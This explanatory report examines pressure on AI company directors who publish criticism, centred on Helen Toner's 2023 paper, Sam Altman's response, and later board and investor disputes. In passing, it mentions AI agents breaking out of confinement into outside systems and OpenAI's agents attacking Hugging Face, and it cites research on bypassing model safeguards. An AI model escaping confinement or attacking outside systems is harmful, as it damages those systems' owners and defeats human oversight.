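# Pressure on AI company board members who publish criticism of their own company

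## Independent directors and why some AI companies chose safety researchers

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have given outside researchers a formal role in company governance. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a board seat in 2021 to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in 2024. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), joined in September 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, instead put outsiders, including Christiano, on a separate trust that elects part of its board.

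These directors often keep their research jobs and continue to publish. Occasionally a director's paper, essay or public statement criticizes the conduct of the company they help govern. Toner co-wrote such a paper in October 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to it. Much of what outsiders know about how AI companies treat directors who publish criticism of them comes from that dispute.

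### What a board does

A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive, oversees that person's work and can dismiss them, while the executives hire the staff and run the business from day to day. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's affairs under the direction of its board. The board decides by a majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting, unless the company's rules require more.

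A single director can vote, ask for information and try to persuade colleagues, but cannot order anything alone. Directors can also try to exert influence by speaking in public, though this is contested.

Directors hold their power for someone else's benefit, which is what the legal word "fiduciary" means in the textbook chapter on directors from Lumen Learning. Three duties follow from that position:

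- The duty of care asks directors to inform themselves and to decide with the attention a sensible person would give the matter.
- The duty of loyalty asks them to put the organisation's interests, or a charity's purpose, before personal or outside interests.
- The duty of confidentiality asks them to keep private what they learn as directors. Lawyers usually treat it as part of loyalty.

None of the three forbids publication itself. A paper based entirely on public information does not breach confidentiality, though another board member might still call it disloyal.

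### What makes a director independent

An independent director is a voting board member who is not an executive of the company and has no material financial tie to it. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and the board itself must find that each of them has no material relationship with the company. A person is automatically ruled out if, within the last three years, the company employed them or paid them more than $120,000 directly in any twelve-month period, apart from director's fees.

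The exchange's stated concern is independence from management, so even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director. That test is loose for safety oversight, because a director with a fortune in company stock may be independent of the chief executive and still have a strong reason to want the next model released on time.

The rules also leave room for a tie that is common among researchers, because universities and research nonprofits rely partly on donations. A director employed by a firm that does enough business with the company fails the independence test, but donations to a tax-exempt organisation do not count as payments under this test. The company only has to disclose a large donation to a charity where the director is an executive, although the board should still consider whether the relationship is material. These rules apply only to listed companies, and OpenAI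 had no listed shares in 2023.

### Whom a board serves and who can dismiss its members

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's account of its own structure, adds that only shareholders can sue directors for failing in their duties, and concludes that all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director without giving a reason, though there are exceptions, such as when board members serve staggered terms. Fellow directors do not have this power, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces to *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which a Delaware court struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board.

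A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve the purpose written into its founding documents, and a state attorney general, rather than an investor, usually enforces that duty. Delaware applies its ordinary corporate rules to nonprofits with "members" in place of shareholders, unless the founding certificate says otherwise. Many nonprofits have no members apart from the directors, who then choose and dismiss one another. A chief executive who wants to remove a critic from such a board may need to persuade only a few other directors, rather than the shareholders who would decide the matter on a shareholder-elected board.

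The public benefit corporation falls between these two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the form lets directors pursue profit, the stated mission and the interests of people the company affects together. It does not, on its own, change who hires and fires directors. Anthropic concedes that the form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

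Both OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added a body with the legal power to remove directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the arrangements as of November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, appoints and removes all of that company's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors.

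| Board | Whom or what the directors serve | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit with no outside members | The nonprofit's stated purpose | Usually the other directors |
| OpenAI's commercial company since October 2025 | Shareholders and a public purpose | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Shareholders and a public purpose | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, shareholders for three |

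Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board. On the commercial company's board they are only observers, who attend meetings without a vote.

### Why a lab would want a working researcher

The most obvious reason to appoint safety researchers is their expertise. Directors depend on what managers tell them, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own staff. A board with no technical member has little choice but to trust those reports on whether a new model is safe to release.

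OpenAI's announcements give this sort of reason. When it appointed Toner, OpenAI (2021) pointed to her knowledge of AI policy, and Altman praised her emphasis on safety. The notice also cited a paper she had co-written, which called for new ways of testing AI models and for sharing information about AI accidents. OpenAI (2024) listed among Kolter's qualifications his team's work from the year before on automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a model release. When Christiano was appointed, the OpenAI Foundation quoted its chair, Bret Taylor, as saying he expected Christiano's technical judgment and his experience of AI safety work in government to strengthen the board's oversight.

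So the company treated published research, including research on how AI systems fail, as a reason to appoint people.

Public credibility is the other likely reason, though this is an inference, since companies don't announce that they appoint people for appearances. The timing of Christiano's appointment is consistent with it. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes renewed scrutiny of OpenAI at that moment, after AI agents had broken out of their confinement and into outside computer systems. A respected outsider on the safety committee reassures people at such a time, but only if they believe the outsider would speak up when things went wrong.

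### Two professions with different rules

A researcher's standing depends on published work and a willingness to follow the evidence. If a researcher writes about the conduct of AI companies but leaves out the one they help govern, the work is likely to look biased. Directors, however, are expected to argue in private and then let the company present a common position to regulators, customers and investors. The company has reason to worry about a director's paper, because readers may take it for inside knowledge even when every fact in it is public.

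Researchers have handled the conflict in different ways. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kolter stayed on his board and, by September 2026, had made no public comment on that year's safety incidents, as Сизов reported. His silence is not evidence that anyone pressured him, since it could reflect confidentiality, caution, or a preference for working inside the committee.

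Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) as he joined. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one reader thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions while others stayed independent. Another found it crazy that people have to choose. One commenter believed Christiano had softened his tone because he was now a director, while another found the text stark compared with his earlier writing. These impressions don't show whether OpenAI asked anything of him, but they suggest that an informed audience expects a director to speak less freely even when nobody has applied any pressure.

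### What counts as pressure

Pressure is any act meant to make a board member retract, fall silent or leave. It can take several forms:

- a reprimand for having published;
- an attempt to remove the director, whether by a vote or by lobbying the people who hold the vote;
- withholding information, which works because directors see mostly what managers show them;
- a legal threat, for instance over an alleged breach of confidence;
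- a financial threat.

Threatening a person's equity gives a company less leverage over an independent director than over an employee. Christiano wrote, in answer to a question under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, that he holds no OpenAI equity, so the company cannot threaten to take his shares.

A chief executive who tells a director that a paper is wrong, sends a list of errors or publishes a rebuttal is engaging in ordinary disagreement about its content. It becomes pressure when the aim is to stop the director from saying such things or to get them off the board. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, because the difference depends on motive and one conversation can include both. A chair who reminds a director of the confidentiality rules after a real leak is doing the job properly, but the same reminder about a paper that contains no secrets looks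 much more like a warning.

Retaliation against employees is also a separate issue. The most prominent recent dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a republished NPR report, the three allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with one of the investigating groups, and that it put nothing in writing. OpenAI denies retaliation and says that all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information more than once. The public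 record does not establish who is right.

Managers can fire an employee and end their salary, but they cannot dismiss a director on their own authority. A chief executive who wants a critical director gone has to go through whoever has the power to remove directors.

### Which cases qualify

In a full case of pressure on a published critic, a board member published criticism of the company and executives or investors responded to it, whether properly or not. Whether the response amounted to pressure is assessed afterwards for each case.

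Toner's is the only known AI case that fully meets the test. She was a voting director, the paper named her own company, and the chief executive reacted to it.

Christiano's case only partly fits the pattern of a company pressuring a director over published criticism. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That faults the company, but he added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The case also lacks a known response from OpenAI. He warned again at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, and Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider, mentions no reaction from the company.

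Two older examples fit more loosely: the outside review panels at DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the AI company DeepMind, and at Axon, which makes police equipment. Their members could criticise in public, but they had no vote on company affairs and none of a director's legal duties. This makes the panels useful for considering the freedom to publish separately from the power to make company decisions.

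News searches covering 2024 to December 2026, which were not exhaustive, turned up no other director who qualifies. They instead found employees who resigned in order to speak, such as the researcher described in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). There may well be cases that never became public. A director who drops a draft after a private conversation with the chair leaves no trace, and, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies do not have to disclose much about how they govern themselves.

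## Helen Toner's 2023 paper and Sam Altman's response

Toner had been on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit for about two years when she published the paper that Altman objected to, *Decoding Intentions*, in October 2023. She wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she worked. Most of the paper is not about OpenAI.

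### What the paper argued

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner asked how governments and companies can show others what they intend to do with AI, and how outsiders can judge whether to believe them. A government may promise to keep its autonomous weapons under human control, but a rival has no easy way to tell whether the promise is sincere. If the rival guesses wrong, it may rush out its own weapons or escalate a crisis that neither side wanted.

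Their answer was the costly signal. This is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in politics, reputation or money, if they back down or fail to follow through. Talk that costs nothing proves little, since someone who plans to break a promise can make it just as easily as someone who plans to keep it. The paper describes four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a government's policy statement on AI or a company's promise to test its models.
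- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future rather than the present. A country that agrees to lasting checks on how it uses AI chips in its data centres takes on a cost of this kind.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can win some of the money back later. A company might spend heavily on making its models easier to interpret and then benefit from the result.

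Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to three cases: military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and private companies' release of large language models. They also warned that signals can have unintended effects. American talk of democratic AI, for instance, could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

The case study on language models compares OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both done more than make public statements. OpenAI had published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, describing the model's risks and what the company did to reduce them. Anthropic had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude.

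The paper said the system card had not worked well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. It also listed complaints others had already made about the two launches, over copyright, the working conditions of people who label training data, and how easily users bypassed the safety controls. The paper viewed Anthropic more favorably, saying the company had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to set off by waiting until another company had released a similar product. It classed this delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up possible revenue.

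These passages are a small part of the paper, in one of its three case studies. Neither company is named in the executive summary or in CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, which advises policymakers on matters such as crisis exercises with allies and competitors. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) on his blog, described the passages as one inoffensive page in a paper that nobody had read.

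Still, it faulted OpenAI by name over its best-known product, and one of OpenAI's directors had signed it.

### How Altman responded

The evidence for what happened next is uneven. It consists of an email that journalists saw, directors' sworn testimony, Toner's public statements, and anonymous accounts.

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper, according to Futurism, which relied on a New York Times report about an email the newspaper had viewed. In the email, Altman reprimanded Toner and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Futurism links that investigation to a leak of users' personal information. Altman wrote that he did not feel they were on the same page about "the damage of all this" and added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

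In the published lines of his email, Altman complains that the paper was damaging but does not point to any mistake in it. The same complaint could be made about an entirely accurate paper, so the email was a fairly mild form of pressure rather than a disagreement about content.

Toner defended the paper. In a December 2023 New Yorker article that drew heavily on unnamed sources, Charles Duhigg reported that she later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might see it. An apology of that kind does not withdraw the paper's argument.

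Duhigg also reported, again citing unnamed people, that Altman approached other directors one by one about replacing her. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist and director, supported part of this account in October 2025, when he testified under oath that he and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave. Toner made a more serious allegation, though not under oath, on a podcast in May 2024. She said that in late October 2023, after the paper came out, Altman started lying to other board members to try to push her off the board.

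The most damaging allegation is that Altman told Sutskever that Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and another of the independent directors, wanted Toner to leave the board because of the paper. The fullest account is Keach Hagey's March 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised her article in *OpenAI #12* and reported that McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz is a firm critic of Altman and considers this alone sufficient reason to fire him, so his summary is better evidence of what Hagey wrote than of how serious the matter was.

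McCauley has since supported the allegation under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, and the court unsealed parts of the depositions in January 2026. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes an exchange in which a lawyer asked McCauley whether the incidents behind Altman's firing included his misrepresentation that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board. She answered yes.

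McCauley's answer is strong evidence of what she said about Toner, which she knows firsthand, and she testified on the basis that Altman had misrepresented it. Her answer is weaker evidence that Altman made the remark, because if he made it to Sutskever in private, she can know of it only from someone else. Sutskever was there, but when a lawyer asked him what he and Altman had discussed about Toner's possible departure, he said he did not remember the specifics, which neither confirms nor contradicts the allegation.

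Altman's side is thinly documented. Someone familiar with his perspective told Duhigg in 2023 that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a board member removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board. If this anonymous account is right, he does not dispute that he tried to remove Toner, and the disagreement is about whether he misled people in doing so. He might, for example, have misunderstood McCauley, or exaggerated something vaguer that she had said. When Altman testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyer questioned him about his honesty in general. According to Futurism's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*, he called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman and said that he had not heard McCauley's testimony. The article includes no answer from him about what he told Sutskever about Toner.

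### What the directors said about the paper under oath

Sutskever gave the most direct testimony on the paper itself, in a deposition on 1 October 2025, when Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned him. He said he remembered that the article praised Anthropic, but not the nature of its criticism. He had found it strange, and a strange thing for Toner to do. When Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for a member of OpenAI's board, he said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". She then asked whether he had supported removing Toner or asking her to leave, and he said he had expressed support "at least at one point".

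Sutskever's view that Toner had come close to crossing a line is worth taking seriously because he had lost faith in Altman. In the same deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had prepared at the request of the independent directors, probably Adam D'Angelo in particular. He opened it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and he testified that he thought Altman should be dismissed.

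There are reasons not to rely too heavily on his account. He was speaking two years after the event and could not recall the paper's criticisms. He called the paper "not far from" inappropriate, which stops short of calling it inappropriate. He also did not say when he had supported Toner's removal or whether he would have voted for it. If Altman did tell him that McCauley wanted Toner gone, his support may have rested partly on a false belief about McCauley's view.

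In her known testimony, McCauley addressed what Altman had claimed about her own position but gave no view on whether Toner should have published. Toner's testimony, which the jury watched on video in May 2026, covered the board's relations with Altman much more broadly. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) do not mention the paper in their notes on the trial for The Verge. Altman's clearest known statement on the paper is still his email.

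### The vote count

Altman could not remove Toner on his own. In October 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, the company's president and another co-founder. The others were Toner, McCauley, and D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

The nonprofit's bylaws determine how many votes are needed to remove a director, but public accounts of the dispute do not give that number. Four of six votes were enough the following month, when Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Four is also the number that the two most likely rules, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority, would require on a board of six. If the rules barred the director facing removal from voting, three of the remaining five votes might have been enough.

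If four votes were needed, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were one short, and D'Angelo was unlikely to provide the fourth. In testimony that Heath quotes, Toner said Altman had emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. Quora's product Poe used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner thought this did not disqualify D'Angelo under the standard the board had agreed on, which ruled out directors closely involved with a company training its own advanced models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was making communication inside the company difficult. The proposal went no further after Toner spoke to Altman by phone.

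If McCauley, the remaining board member, had really wanted Toner to go, there would have been four votes, and Sutskever would have had good reason to think the matter nearly settled. This would explain why a false report about McCauley in particular could be useful, but nobody has testified that Altman was counting votes this way.

Who filled the board's empty seats mattered more than Toner's own vote. The board had once had nine members, but three had left and not been replaced. The directors had discussed candidates for months. According to Heath, they considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with more of a commercial startup background, that he stalled, and that he helped cause the board's "significantly" deadlocked state over adding a safety expert.

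One would expect a board split three against three to deadlock. Under Delaware's usual rule, a majority of the directors in office fills vacancies, unless the organisation's own documents provide otherwise. The table below applies that rule and assumes that Sutskever and the new directors vote with Altman.

| Stage | Directors in office | Votes needed | Altman's side | Other side | Who can fill empty seats |
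|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Neither side |
| Toner removed | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Altman's side, if Sutskever agrees |
| One ally appointed | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Altman's side, if Sutskever agrees |
| Two allies appointed | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Altman's side, even without Sutskever |

In the comment that Willison reposted, Gwern regarded the paper as a pretext for removing Toner. He argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which Altman could have used to appoint a friendly director and then others, until the only body overseeing the chief executive was permanently on his side.

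The arithmetic works, but it depends heavily on Sutskever. If Toner had gone and nobody had replaced her, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have held three votes out of five, enough for a majority to dismiss Altman. He would have been safe from them only once an ally filled a seat, which would have left them with three votes out of six. (Under a two-thirds rule, he would have been safe as soon as Toner left, because two-thirds of five rounds up to four.)

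Gwern's claim about motive is harder to establish. He thought an executive as experienced as Altman obviously knew how the votes stood. But Mowshowitz notes that Altman had let three directors, whom Mowshowitz regards as Altman's allies, leave the board without replacing them, a serious blunder for anyone carefully counting votes. The attempt to remove D'Angelo fits Gwern's theory better. D'Angelo had published nothing against OpenAI, and Toner testified that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse because he had become more active in overseeing the company. If she was right, the paper gave Altman an occasion to act against a director he might have wanted to remove anyway. But this is her reading of his motives, and a chief executive could sincerely worry about the conflict of interest of a director whose company sells access to a rival's models.

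### Whether Toner should have published

Altman's objection about the FTC has some merit. Companies under investigation try to be careful about what their leaders say in public, because a regulator can cite those statements against them. Toner's defenders can answer that the facts in the passage were already public, so the paper gave investigators no new information. No public evidence shows that the FTC used the paper.

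That answer only partly addresses Altman's concern, which was the weight of a director's name rather than the release of new information. The better reply is that his standard would forbid too much. If "any amount of criticism" is harmful during an investigation, directors would have to stay silent until it ended, which can take years. That is also when the public has most reason to want to hear from someone who is not on the company's payroll.

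The paper's praise for Anthropic seems to have annoyed people at least as much as its criticism, and it was the only part Sutskever still remembered. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies competed directly. During the deposition, Eddy also asked about Toner's personal connections to Anthropic. Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Eddy seemed to be suggesting that Toner was not a neutral judge between the two companies. Sutskever knew only vaguely about some of these links, and nothing in his answers showed that they had influenced the paper.

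The comparison also had a scholarly purpose. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wanted an example of a company giving something up to show restraint, and a delayed release was a clear one. They treated OpenAI's system card as another attempt to show restraint, so the passage did more than criticise one company and promote another. Even so, Toner could have asked Imbrie and Daniels to publish that case study without her. Stepping aside from a comparison between one's own organisation and its rival is a normal precaution, and it would have done the paper very little harm.

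Critics also complain that Toner gave her colleagues no warning, and on this point they have the better case. No public account describes her showing the other directors a draft, and her apology suggests that she had not thought enough about how they would take it. Asking directors to show their work in advance is risky, since a chief executive who sees a draft can press for changes before anyone outside knows there was anything to change. But Toner could have told the board what was coming a few days before publication without inviting edits.

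The strongest argument for Toner is that OpenAI should have expected her to publish policy research about AI companies. She wrote the paper as part of her work at Georgetown, and OpenAI had cited her earlier research when it appointed her. The counterargument is that her academic post did not suspend her duties as a director, and readers who knew of both roles would not separate them.

As a nonprofit director, Toner owed her loyalty to OpenAI's mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the same principle to the jury at the 2026 trial (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was not testifying about Toner's paper, but the principle he described is standard in nonprofit governance.

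On that view, embarrassing OpenAI's commercial business was not disloyal in itself. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director could reasonably believe that an honest comparison of how companies release their models served that mission. Altman could answer that OpenAI needed money, staff and regulators' goodwill to pursue the mission, so harming the company also harmed the mission. He could add that a director who disliked the launch of ChatGPT could have said so in the boardroom, where she had a vote.

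The second answer is less convincing than it sounds. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being well informed. She therefore had no chance to argue against the launch beforehand, but she could have pressed for changes afterwards without writing a paper.

Toner had good grounds for publishing but handled her colleagues poorly. Altman was entitled to tell her so, and even to ask the board openly whether she should stay. If he misrepresented one director's views to another to get Toner removed, none of this would justify it.

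### How far the paper led to Altman's dismissal

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, a few weeks after the paper came out, and early press coverage put the quarrel near the centre of the story. Toner gave some support to that version in a podcast interview, where, according to Fortune (2024), she said matters came to a head after the paper appeared. In the same interview, she called the paper "way overplayed in the press". The two statements are compatible because she was saying that what mattered was Altman's response, which came when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

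Testimony about the period before the paper supports her. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, and that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any one action, led to the firing. The Daily Journal reported her testimony as describing a broader pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight.

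McCauley's deposition gives the most detailed breakdown. In the exchange that Heath quotes, she agreed that all six of these were factors:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his statement that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a review by that safety board;
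- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release;
- his misrepresentation of what she had said about Toner;
- his misrepresentation that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Only one of the six relates to the paper, and it concerns Altman's conduct afterwards. Several of the others clearly predate the paper. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The claim about the three enhancements dates from the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book about OpenAI, and Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one of them.

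All of this comes from people who voted to fire Altman and have an interest in showing that they acted on principle. Toner has a particular reason to play down the paper, because the dismissal looks worse if it was a response to an attempt to remove her from the board. McCauley also didn't name the six factors unprompted, since a lawyer supplied them one at a time for her to confirm. It is unclear how much the episode involving the paper mattered relative to the other five, though Mowshowitz thought it was the most serious of Altman's deceptions.

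Sutskever's role in the firing is the best evidence that the directors did not dismiss Altman over the paper. He disliked the paper and for a time supported removing Toner, so he had no wish to retaliate on her behalf. Yet he raised his concerns about Altman with her, prepared the long memo, and recommended dismissal. In his testimony, he linked the memo to complaints about how Altman treated executives, with much of the material coming from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He later acknowledged that he had relied too readily on what she told him. That raises doubts about some of the accusations but does not connect them to the paper.

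Some commentators saw the firing as a fight over the pace of AI development, and Toner's paper as an early move in it. Toner denied this after she left the board, writing in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". McCauley's testimony, as The Mendocino Voice reports it, also centres on trust. She described resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior staff had brought to the board. Three of her six items involve safety reviews, but McCauley's complaint in each was that Altman had misled people about a review or failed to inform them about it.

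The paper probably affected the timing of Altman's dismissal more than the decision to dismiss him. The directors already had their grievances by late October, and Altman's reaction gave them a new one that they could check by comparing their accounts. It also showed that they might soon lose their majority. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, only three of the four directors who dismissed him in November would have remained on the six-member board, one short of a majority.

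## Investors, staff and lawyers against the OpenAI board, 2023 to 2026

The OpenAI board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, in a noon video meeting that every director except Brockman attended. Sutskever gave Altman the news, according to a post by Brockman that Fortune (2023) quotes. The board made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. He was supposed to stay as president but resigned the same day. That left four directors: Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever.

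Nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. Investors had invested in a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, so they had no say in who ran the nonprofit. Anyone who wanted Altman back had to persuade the directors to reverse his dismissal or resign. The pressure on them was about the dismissal rather than Toner's paper, and there is no sign that anyone asked her to retract it. The same methods could still work against a director who had published something unwelcome.

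The directors helped their opponents by explaining very little. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, so staff and investors had to guess what he had done.

Altman was much better at organising support. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that he flew home to San Francisco, set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" and, according to his phone records, spent more than twelve hours a day on calls (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). At the 2026 trial he told the jury that he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to return (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both accounts could be true of different days, but Mowshowitz thinks the New Yorker's version does not fit Altman's claim that he was ready to accept the firing until others fought back.

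### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Microsoft had the most money at stake, having committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. It also supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, yet it had no seat on the board. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, immediately began planning how to reinstate Altman. Within three days, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. OpenAI's staff understood that Microsoft would hire them too.

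Nadella made no public threat against any director and said he still wanted to work with OpenAI. People who resign in protest normally lose their income and their project, but his offer let OpenAI's employees leave together and continue their work under Altman at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost almost all its staff.

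On 20 November 2023, OpenAI staff wrote in an open letter that they might leave for Microsoft unless all the current directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They addressed the whole board and did not single out Toner. Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed, although the letter called for his resignation too.

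The number of signatures may overstate confidence in Altman, because two of the signatories had criticized him. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's account of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. She had earlier complained to the board about how Altman managed people. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she testified in her deposition for the 2026 trial that he had told her something untrue about whether a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever, who had written the memo accusing Altman of lying, testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

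Some employees may have signed the letter calling for Altman's return even though they distrusted him. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said employees had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return with a new board or the end of the company. She also said some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was defending her own decision, and most of the people who signed have never explained why. Many probably did want Altman back, since he had led the company through a very successful year and the board had given them no specific reason to think he should go.

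### Thrive Capital and the talk of lawsuits

Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome. Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. It put the deal on hold after the board dismissed Altman. The purchase went ahead in early 2024, after he had returned.

Thrive's money was going to employees rather than to OpenAI, so the suspension gave employees a personal reason to want the crisis to end quickly but did not leave the company short of cash. It put pressure on the whole board through the company's staff.

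Thrive may not have intended the suspension as a threat. It had agreed on a price for shares in a company run by Altman, and any sensible buyer would have wanted to reconsider once he was gone and most of the staff might follow. The suspension had much the same effect whatever Thrive intended, but it counts as pressure under the definition used here only if Thrive meant it to force the directors out, and Thrive's reasons are not public.

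Reuters reported on 20 November, citing unnamed people, that some other investors, fearing large losses, were asking lawyers about their options for suing the directors as a group. No investor is known to have sued the directors.

Investors would have found a lawsuit difficult to win. OpenAI had warned them in its founding terms that the nonprofit's mission came before their returns, and suggested they think of their investment as something like a donation. A director who put the mission first was doing what investors had agreed to. Investors might have argued instead that the board was careless to dismiss a chief executive without preparing for what would come next. That complaint is more serious, but a court would have taken months or years to decide it, and the company looked likely to lose its staff within days.

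Still, a weak case can frighten the director it targets. A director with a university salary has more to fear from a long lawsuit than an investment fund does, even if the company eventually pays the legal bills. It is unknown whether this influenced Toner or McCauley.

### Attacks over effective altruism

Some investors attacked the directors' beliefs. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have set back the benefits of AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. According to Robison, Khosla was referring to Toner's ties to the movement.

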